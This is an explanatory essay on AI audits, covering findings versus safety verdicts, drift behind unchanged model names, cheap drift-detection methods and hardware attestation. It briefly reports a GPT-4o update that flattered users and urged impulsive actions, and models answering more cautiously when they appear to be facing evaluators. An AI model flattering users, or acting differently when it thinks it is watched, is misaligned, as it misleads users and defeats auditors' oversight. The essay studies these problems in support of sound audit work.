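# Dated findings and safety verdicts in AI audits

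## What an AI audit reports and what it concludes

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, by someone who reports the result to others. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a diagnostic tool in a hospital, a chatbot on a shop's website, or one of the large general-purpose models on which such products run. Auditors combine testing the system, reading internal documents and interviewing staff as the job allows. They can report what the system did in a particular test on a particular day, and they can also conclude that it meets a requirement or is safe. Such a conclusion depends on test results, but also on much that tests can't provide. People who design audits disagree about whether one report should include both the findings and the conclusion, and about who should be responsible for each.

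### Findings, verdicts and certificates

A *finding* is a statement of what an auditor observed when applying a stated procedure to an identified system on a stated date. A *verdict* is a statement of whether a system meets a requirement. Accountants call their verdict an opinion. The auditor makes a finding against a *named standard*, a published requirement or test set with a version number, so that later readers can tell which one was used.

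ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives the most careful account of how a finding becomes a verdict, though it comes from outside AI. It is a vocabulary from the two international bodies that write standards for industry, and it covers everything from testing a product to accrediting the laboratory that tests it. *Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that an object meets specified requirements. Someone selects what to examine and determines its characteristics, for instance by testing. Someone then reviews whether the selection and testing were adequate to the requirement, and decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets it. If it does, a statement follows, called an attestation. An attestation by a third party is certification, or accreditation if it vouches for the competence of a body that itself carries out assessments. A *certificate* is the document that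 records a third party's verdict after certification, so that others can rely on it, usually for a fixed period.

Findings come from testing and the verdict comes from the decision, although ISO/IEC allow a tester to comment on whether the object fulfils the requirement. The decision is about whether the evidence demonstrates fulfilment, so a system that falls short may be bad or may just not have been tested enough. Attestation has only a positive form. An assessor can decide against a product, but the vocabulary has no counterpart to the certificate for announcing that decision, so a public that sees only certificates will not learn of negative decisions.

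People use these terms more loosely in AI. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a study based on interviews with 15 professionals and experts, describe an audit broadly as a process for scrutinising a system or the policies around it, and note that many people use the word interchangeably with "assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two: an audit looks at outcomes, usually after deployment and in a punitive spirit, while assurance also covers the process and can run throughout development. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit more strictly, as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. They define an *evaluation* as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses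 the properties of a system or its operator. An evaluation can therefore stop at a measurement, while an audit must also provide that assurance.

Older industries would favor the stricter usage. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list the conditions that aerospace certification places on an audit: independent external auditors, a traceable process under a standard or certification framework, and tests at the same level as the fault, so that a fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. Work called an AI audit often doesn't meet these conditions. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how AI systems fit together with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. The search dates from November 2024 and covers only one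 part of the field, so the figure may not hold for AI audits generally, but it is consistent with a practice that is still developing its methods. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "audit" on a report's cover whether it contains findings, a verdict or both.

### Who commissions, performs and reads an audit

The developer of a system often commissions and pays for the audit. A prospective buyer can also do this, and governments run their own tests by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

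The developer's own staff, a consultancy, a nonprofit laboratory or a public institute may carry out an AI audit. The law sometimes leaves the choice open. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act provides for conformity assessment both by the provider's own internal control and by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets out who may audit and certify AI management systems. A management system is a company's set of procedures for handling its AI, so a certificate covers those procedures and doesn't establish how any given chatbot behaves.

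"Third party" can also mislead, because its definition varies. In *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues call an auditor a third party only if it has no contract with the company under audit; an auditor with such a contract is a second party. The ISO/IEC definitions disregard the contract. They define a third party as anyone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user, and a second party as someone who has such an interest, such as a purchaser. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is a first party. An auditing firm that a chatbot company hires and pays could therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definitions and a second party in *Going pro?*. A certificate requires a third party only in the ISO/IEC sense, so the company whose product is certified may also be paying for the audit.

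Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the readers of AI audits, and expect businesses and government agencies to rely on audits when choosing what to buy. An engineer at the developer wants to see each failed answer, an insurer wants a failure rate, and a purchasing officer may want a yes or a no. Few of these readers could repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets, but the people furthest from the test learn the least about how the auditor reached the result.

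### One result, written twice

Consider an invented case. A company is thinking of buying a customer-service chatbot and has set a limit: the chatbot may fail no more than 2% of the time. On 3 March 2026 an auditor sends it 1,000 prompts from version 2.1 of a named test set and records 12 failures. As a finding, the result reads:

> On 3 March 2026 the auditor sent the chatbot 1,000 prompts from version 2.1 of the test set. Under that version's scoring rules, 12 of the answers (1.2%) were failures.

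As a certificate, it might read:

> The chatbot meets the buyer's requirement of a failure rate no higher than 2% and is safe to use in customer service. This verdict is valid from 3 March 2026 to 2 March 2027.

The auditor who signs the certificate may well be right, but is vouching for several things that nobody observed on 3 March. Most obviously, the test took place on one day but the certificate covers a full year, during which the provider may alter the chatbot without changing its name (the problem of drift).

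The auditor saw answers to 1,000 prompts that the test set's makers wrote or chose, but the buyer's customers will use the chatbot in other ways. They will write in other languages, paste in long complaints and try to talk it into refunds. Performance on one sort of task can be a poor guide to performance on a similar one. The British government's AI Security Institute found that results in its tests of hacking skills varied greatly between areas of cyber work, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore cautions against reading a low score in one area as reassurance about the rest. Answers can also depend on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was dealing with. The effects were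 small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told they were dealing with employees of AI laboratories. A chatbot that recognises an auditor may therefore answer more cautiously than it would with customers.

The certificate also generalizes from a count. The chatbot failed twelve times in 1,000, but "a failure rate no higher than 2%" describes how it behaves in general. Inferring that rate from the count requires a decision rule that allows for chance.

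Finally, the verdict depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the buyer's customers have 50,000 conversations a month with the chatbot and the audit's rates hold there, with at most one failure per conversation. A 1.2% failure rate would mean 600 failures a month, and the 2% limit would allow 1,000. Whether a business can accept 1,000 failures depends on whether the chatbot has given out the wrong opening hours or told someone that a recalled heater is fine to use. Testing more prompts can't settle that. Somebody chose the 2% limit, for good or bad reasons, and the certificate presents that choice as a fact about the chatbot by calling it "safe". Another buyer with a 1% limit would have to reject the same chatbot on the same evidence. That buyer could work this out from the finding, but not from the certificate alone, which gives the 2% limit without the number of failures.

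The finding involves judgement, because the makers of the test set decided what counts as a failure and gave each of the 12 failures the same weight. But the finding includes the test set's name and version, so a sceptic who thinks version 2.1 is too lenient can examine it and explain why. An auditor who adds that 1.2% is less than 2% is still reporting a finding, since any reader could do that arithmetic. Writing that the chatbot *meets the requirement* is a verdict, because a reader may then rely on the auditor's word for everything the arithmetic leaves out.

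### Four positions

Whether auditors should keep findings separate from verdicts, and who should make each, can no longer wait. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says few organisations can do such work on the most advanced models. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that a fixed standard for AI is unlikely to suffice even a year later, and want a permanent board to keep revising it. Meanwhile, each new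 auditor must decide whether to deliver findings or a verdict, and the public will hear either one called an "audit".

Some people think auditors should report findings without judging whether a system is safe. The AI Security Institute took this position after its first year of testing, saying that an evaluation gives a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities and that the science was too young to certify anything as safe. That argument could weaken as the science matures. A stronger one is that auditors can honestly vouch only for what they observed. But someone still decides whether to release the system. techUK (2024), a trade association, had already explained in February of that year that the institute did not intend its tests to label systems "safe" or "unsafe" and that the decision to release a system stayed with its developer, which has the most to gain from releasing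 it.

Another answer is to have auditors report findings and a separate body give the verdict. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both because the skills are so different. Being good at breaking into computer systems doesn't make someone good at assessing a company's overall risk. A tester who doesn't have to give a verdict also has less reason to slant the results towards one. In practice the roles already overlap. Buck's table of projects lists METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as a producer of facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities and as an analyst when it reviews a risk report by Anthropic. Separating the roles also makes the deciding body depend on facts it did not gather, most of which Buck expects to come from the companies.

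Brundage and colleagues would attach *validity conditions* to an audit's conclusion, because a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can mislead within days or weeks. These conditions are stated circumstances, and the conclusion lapses when they no longer hold. The chatbot's certificate might hold only while the provider leaves the underlying model and its instructions unchanged. The advantage is that readers get a usable answer that expires when the grounds for it do. Someone has to monitor the conditions, though, and for a hosted system the provider is usually best placed to see when one has failed.

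Ordinary certificates can lapse too, but on a set date or because the issuer withdraws them. Their great advantage is that people can use them without understanding the test. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for licensed private verifiers that would check AI systems against safety outcomes set by government. A company that passed would gain a signal that customers trust, a clearer legal position and easier access to insurance. Fathom has an interest here, since it promotes model legislation for the scheme, but readers do need certificates they can use without expertise, because a small firm buying a chatbot cannot employ someone to interpret test sets.

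The standing objection is that auditors have a financial reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading proposals developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns, more broadly, that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Auditors who report only findings face the same pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. A dependent auditor could make the chatbot look better by picking an easy test set, but the finding would include the test set's name and version, which a competitor or a suspicious buyer could look up.

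## Whether the system in use is the system that was tested

The finding about the invented shop chatbot recorded the date, the number of prompts and the version of the test set, but identified the system only as "the chatbot". A manager who reads it in June cannot tell from that name whether the chatbot now answering customers is the one the auditor tested in March, and has to assume that it is.

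### What a model's name covers

Most businesses that use a large model reach it through a provider's application programming interface (API). They send text and the name of the model they want, and the provider's servers send back an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what shapes that answer. It depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the system prompt, a standing instruction that customers usually can't see. The provider may add a search through stored documents, filters against misuse, and settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The answer also depends on the software and hardware that run all of this. Together, these parts make up the *configuration*. A provider can change any of them without changing the model's name, and if the system then behaves differently,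 it has *drifted*.

Auditors of ordinary software can check whether the system in use is the one they tested. An auditor of a router's firmware can record its hash, a short string computed from the file, and any later change to the file will produce a different hash. An AI model's name only determines where the provider's servers send a request, so the name can stay the same when the model changes.

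Providers intend some model names to lead to different models over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat while replacing the model behind it, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Google and Anthropic also offer names that lead to the latest or recommended version. A careful auditor will therefore use a *pinned model name* such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the provider says always leads to the same model. That promise may not cover the filters, prompts and machines around the model.

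The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service sells OpenAI's models with a content filter on by default, which OpenAI's own API lacks. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not. Users of chat products know even less. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

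### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the problem. An identifier *i*, such as a model name, is used on an occasion *c*, defined by the time, region, customer account and so on. A *resolution* *r* maps the identifier to the configuration *s* that answers on that occasion, so *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*. If the identifier resolves to no configuration, perhaps because the provider has retired the model, the result is ⊥. The identifier has *referential stability* over a set of occasions *C*, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

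A claim about a system is *bound* if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds for all the occasions on which people will rely on the claim, and *r*(*i*) isn't ⊥. Otherwise it is *unbound*, though it may still be true. Saying that the shop's chatbot fails 1.2% of the time means that some configuration failed 12 times in 1,000 and that customers reach that same configuration. The auditor can vouch for the count, but the claim about what customers reach can become false even if the test contained no mistakes.

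The more a claim covers, the more stable the system has to be. The finding of 3 March holds only if the chatbot's name led to a single configuration while the auditor was sending prompts. The certificate holds only if the name leads to that configuration for a year, for every customer and in every region where the chatbot runs. A finding is therefore much easier to tie to a specific configuration than a verdict is, even when both are based on the same 1,000 answers.

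Read strictly, the definition makes a name unstable as soon as the provider swaps one server for another. But Ristea and Mavroudis also write that a resolution fails when a name leads to more than one *materially* different configuration, and the definition leaves open which differences are material. That depends on the claim. A new type of chip probably doesn't affect whether the chatbot invents refund policies, but it could matter a good deal to a claim that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question.

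### Three incidents

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

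OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Its own tests hadn't revealed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. An outside auditor who ran similar tests on 26 April might well have reported that nothing was wrong. OpenAI describes the update as one to GPT-4o *in ChatGPT*, so an auditor who used a dated model name through the API may never have tested the flattering version.

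Frozen weights don't guarantee steady answers. When users complained in April 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024), that the model file never changed and that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded it from a frozen copy. He couldn't see anywhere that drift could happen. In August and early September 2025, however, three separate faults in the serving infrastructure, which then ran on three hardware platforms, intermittently made Claude's answers worse, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who sent that model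 1,000 prompts at the peak could have expected about 160 of them to run into a fault, with no sign of it in the model's name.

Where the auditor tests also matters. In March and April 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users so in the product. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April, and none affected the API. An audit of the same models through the API during those weeks would have been accurate for the API but would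 have missed the problems in Claude Code.

### What providers disclose

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing what they run. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine of them on how well they document changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic's safety evaluation names a fixed version that customers can call. Even there, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. None of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the system answering an API request is the one that was evaluated.

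OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good example because the company documented it at length. The GPT-5 safety report gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores. One person scored all nine providers for the scorecard, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scorecard measures what companies publish, so it can't show how often the system tested differs from the system served.

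Some of OpenAI's API responses carry a field called system_fingerprint, which the company says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time, in batches of 100, from one account in the United States, with the random seed and all other settings fixed, so differences in the field should have come from OpenAI's side.

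| Model name requested | Pinned name? | Share of the most common value | Distinct fingerprint values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | yes | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | yes | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | yes | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | no | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | yes | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | no | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six names are pinned, and none of those four came close to having a single fingerprint. Even for the steadiest, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, two responses picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than one time in five. The fingerprints do contain some information, since the undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two dated versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o pointed to the August version at the time.

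Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't reliably support a claim about a system, and their figures support that conclusion. The study doesn't show whether the models themselves were unstable, because it compared the field's values rather than the models' answers. OpenAI has never publicly documented exactly what makes the value change, so the 129 values for the August version might represent 129 server arrangements whose answers no customer could tell apart. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

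### Measuring changes in the answers

The other approach is to ignore labels and measure the system's output. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, in a paper that did much to draw attention to changing behaviour. But OpenAI had labelled those versions as different, so the comparison couldn't show a system changing while its label stayed the same. Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

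Gao, Liang and Guestrin formalized the problem in 2025 as *model equality testing*, which tests whether two APIs, or one API at two different times, give the same distribution of answers to every prompt. Their method collects answers from each system and compares them position by position. If answers from different systems differ more than answers from the same system do, the two systems are probably not the same. The method works with ordinary text alone, though it requires a large amount.

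Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal in log-probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs will return the logarithms of the highest ones. A single token of text shows only which candidate was chosen, whereas the log-probabilities also show how likely each of the top candidates was.

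The test begins with a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and a request for one token in reply. The API returns that token with the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because of the run-to-run randomness of shared servers, so the tester repeats the request *N* times in each of the two periods under comparison. If a token appears in some of the returned lists but not in others, the tester fills each gap with the lowest value in that list. The tester then averages each token's log-probability within each period and takes the mean of the absolute differences:

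S = (1/*n*) × Σ |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|, summed over all *n* tokens.

Suppose that only two tokens ever appear, and that one averages −0.50 in March and −0.52 in June, while the other averages −1.60 in March and −1.90 in June. The differences are 0.02 and 0.30, so S is 0.16.

The tester uses a permutation test to check whether 0.16 is more than chance would produce. A computer pools all 2*N* responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two halves and recalculates S. If nothing changed between March and June, the real split is effectively another random split. If only 4 random splits in 1,000 give an S of 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester has good reason to conclude that something changed.

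Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models, from which they made 290 altered versions by retraining them slightly, deleting some of the weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the clearer advantage over the algebra questions is price. At GPT-4.1 rates, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Log-probability tracking could also often detect a single step of retraining.

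They then queried 189 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a hosting company's customers still depend on what the company chooses to run. Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, so a one-year certificate for an endpoint in the sample would span nearly one on average. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

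OpenAI had no suspected changes on 19 endpoints. At the average rate it would have had about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft's Azure had two on four endpoints. But the rule for the commercial endpoints was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It compared one day's responses with the next day's, and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed, on average, by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers had reason to be so strict, because they didn't know when real changes had occurred and couldn't have checked the extra alarms from a looser rule. OpenAI's clean record therefore rules out large, sudden shifts in the answer to "x", but smaller changes, or changes made gradually over several weeks, could have gone unnoticed.

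### Border inputs

Log-probability tracking often cannot be used, because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answers.

The method relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, which the paper calls *border inputs*. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses among candidate tokens. If tokens A and B have scores *z*A and *z*B, the odds of A over B at temperature *T* are e^((*z*A − *z*B)/*T*). Suppose the scores are equal and an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds move from 1:1 to about 1.01:1, a change that would take an enormous number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about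 22,000:1, so a prompt that used to produce A and B equally often now almost always produces A.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the best possible test loses all its power on prompts with one clear favourite, while on prompts with a tie the signal grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights. Exact ties are common on real servers, although they should almost never happen if scores can take any value. This is probably because computers round their numbers and because identical requests don't always produce identical scores.

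To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, keeps those that get more than one answer, and then samples each one 50 times as a reference. Every later check samples five border inputs three times each and measures how far the new mix of answers is from the reference. A single prompt would give too many false alarms, because three samples from a prompt with two equally likely answers all agree one time in four. On deliberately altered models, the method reached an accuracy of about 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

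The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they had checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog independently confirms one of these, whereas none of the 37 suspected changes in the earlier study had independent confirmation. According to the changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January. A customer who kept using the old name and relied on an audit done before the redirect would have been relying on a test of a different model.

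### Changed servers and changed behaviour

Log-probability tracking detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 fingerprint values for this pinned name from March to May 2026. The findings appear to conflict, but OpenAI may have changed its practice between the two periods.

Both results could still hold, even for the same weeks. The fingerprint describes the serving setup, and a provider can move a model to different machines or update the software without visibly affecting its answers. The tracking method also averages over a day of responses. If OpenAI spread its requests over the same mixture of servers on two days, the averages would agree even if individual responses carried many different fingerprints. Recording fingerprints and log-probabilities from the same requests would show whether the answers shift when the fingerprint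 changes, but neither study did this.

A change in the answers need not affect safety either. On one endpoint of a host called Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and the researchers suspect a superficial change in how the host converts tokens into text. The monitor still counted this as a change, and it would presumably also flag an update that made a model more careful. For an auditor, it is more worrying that the monitor could miss a change that does affect safety. A provider could remove a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and the reply to "x" would probably stay exactly the same. Chauvin and colleagues present log-probability tracking as an inexpensive alarm that can prompt a fuller investigation. That use is sensible, provided nobody takes the lack of an alarm as evidence that the old test results still hold.

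Outside monitoring also depends on the provider allowing it. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard have terms of service that forbid benchmarking, or that restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test queries and answer them as before.

### Hardware attestation

A provider could use hardware to give outsiders evidence for its account of what it runs. Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the processor can also sign a statement of what it has loaded there.

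*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how this could work for a public agency that uses AI to assess applications. The processor computes a hash over the software, the model weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and adds the time and a one-off number so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. An independent verifier, who never needs to see the weights, compares the hash with a list of approved hashes that the agency has already published. If anyone has altered the prompt template since then, the hashes won't match.

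*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the audit itself. The developer loads an encrypted model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that scores them. The environment runs the test, signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, the environment checks that the model it has loaded matches the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This would let the shop's manager confirm in June that the model answering customers was the one that failed 12 times in March. Ristea and Mavroudis regard a claim about an attested configuration as bound as long as the attestation system remains intact, because any change to the configuration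 produces a different statement.

The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, which used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, was expensive to run. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on a similar ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs such models. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Sealing the environment multiplied the cost by 2.2, and doing without a graphics processor multiplied it by nearly 22. Newer graphics processors support sealed environments themselves, and the researchers thought a production system using them might cost only five times as much as ordinary service.

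Limited memory forced them to compress the model as well. Their scheme can attest that a compressed model derives from the full one, and they argue that auditing the compressed model is therefore a valid approximation of auditing the full one. But a signature can only prove where the compressed model came from. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam correctly, against 58.9% for the full model, which also ran with a different context size. If a provider audits the compressed model and sells the full one, the finding is about a system that customers don't use.

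Attestation still requires readers to trust whoever makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, and researchers have already found several ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on equipment from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's equipment could then expose the model or the secret test questions. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must set up the environment honestly, and that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole system. Attestation also doesn't cover anything outside the sealed area, such as a separate filter that screens answers before customers see them.

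Above all, the provider has to take part. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell sealed environments to cloud customers, but neither offers attested answers through the API of its main AI service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively). Replicate, a hosting company, uses a simpler method. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can record the hash and return to the same version later. Without attestation, customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash, but this is more than Abraham and Bucknall found at any other company they examined.

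Even if hosted models became attestable, auditors would still have to decide how much variation to allow. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o may run on dozens of server arrangements in a single month, and each could have its own hash. The published list would need an entry for every arrangement that counts as the audited system. Auditors couldn't use the hashes to decide which arrangements qualify, because a harmless software update and the removal of a safety filter would each produce a new hash.

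## The named standard and the contents of the record

A reader who knows exactly which configuration answered on 3 March still can't tell what the chatbot's 12 failures were without knowing the test set, how the auditor used it, and who or what marked the answers. The named standard should settle much of this in advance, and the auditor has to record the rest.

### What a standard needs

A finding needs a testable requirement, such as "the chatbot never gives a refund period that differs from the shop's published policy". With a broad aim such as "a chatbot should be accurate and helpful", two auditors could disagree about whether almost any answer meets it. WCAG, the guidelines for accessible websites, breaks its aims down into numbered, testable criteria. An audit standard also needs a procedure for asking the questions, a scoring rule for turning answers into a result, and a version number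 so that readers can find the text that applied on the day of the audit.

A model's score on a test can depend heavily on the procedure used. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model that scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks its answers. Both scores were genuine MMLU results, but nobody could compare them without knowing which harness produced each one.

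Evaluators also change tests without renaming them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI, in its report on the o3 model, used a published test about laboratory protocols called ProtocolQA but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. OpenAI had a good reason to make the test harder and more realistic, and it disclosed the change. A reader who saw only the name would still compare the score with results from an easier test.

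Many AI audits are not based on an established standard. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on how AI systems fit together with other components, and fewer than 5% cite an established standard or certification. The documents contain more than 28 approaches and name 33 qualities to assess, from technical performance to fairness. The average document covers seven qualities, and one lists 18. Some qualities include others. In one audit catalogue, "trust" covers fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security.

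Of the 58 documents, 20 (34.5%) produce a categorical result, such as pass or fail. At most two of the 58 can have cited an established standard, so at least 18 of the 20 reach their results without citing one. The review excluded ISO's own standards, and its searches ended before ISO/IEC 42006:2025 came out. Commercial auditors may therefore do better, but they will find little agreed material in the research to work from.

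### Standards for the system, the company and the auditor

A standard can apply to how a system behaves, how a company manages its AI, or how an auditor works. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI. It requires the company to have an AI policy, give people responsibility for AI, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and regularly review whether its procedures work. An auditor can check all this from documents and interviews. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for chatbots, and could hardly set one that suited hospitals, banks and shops alike. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, says that ISO standards set objectives and benchmark organisations turn them into metrics.

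ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the standard regulates these bodies' impartiality, which concerns who controls and pays the auditor. The paper argues that an audit can also lack independence if the auditor uses an AI tool built on the same model as the system under audit, so that both miss the same faults, or relies on logs that the audited company could have altered.

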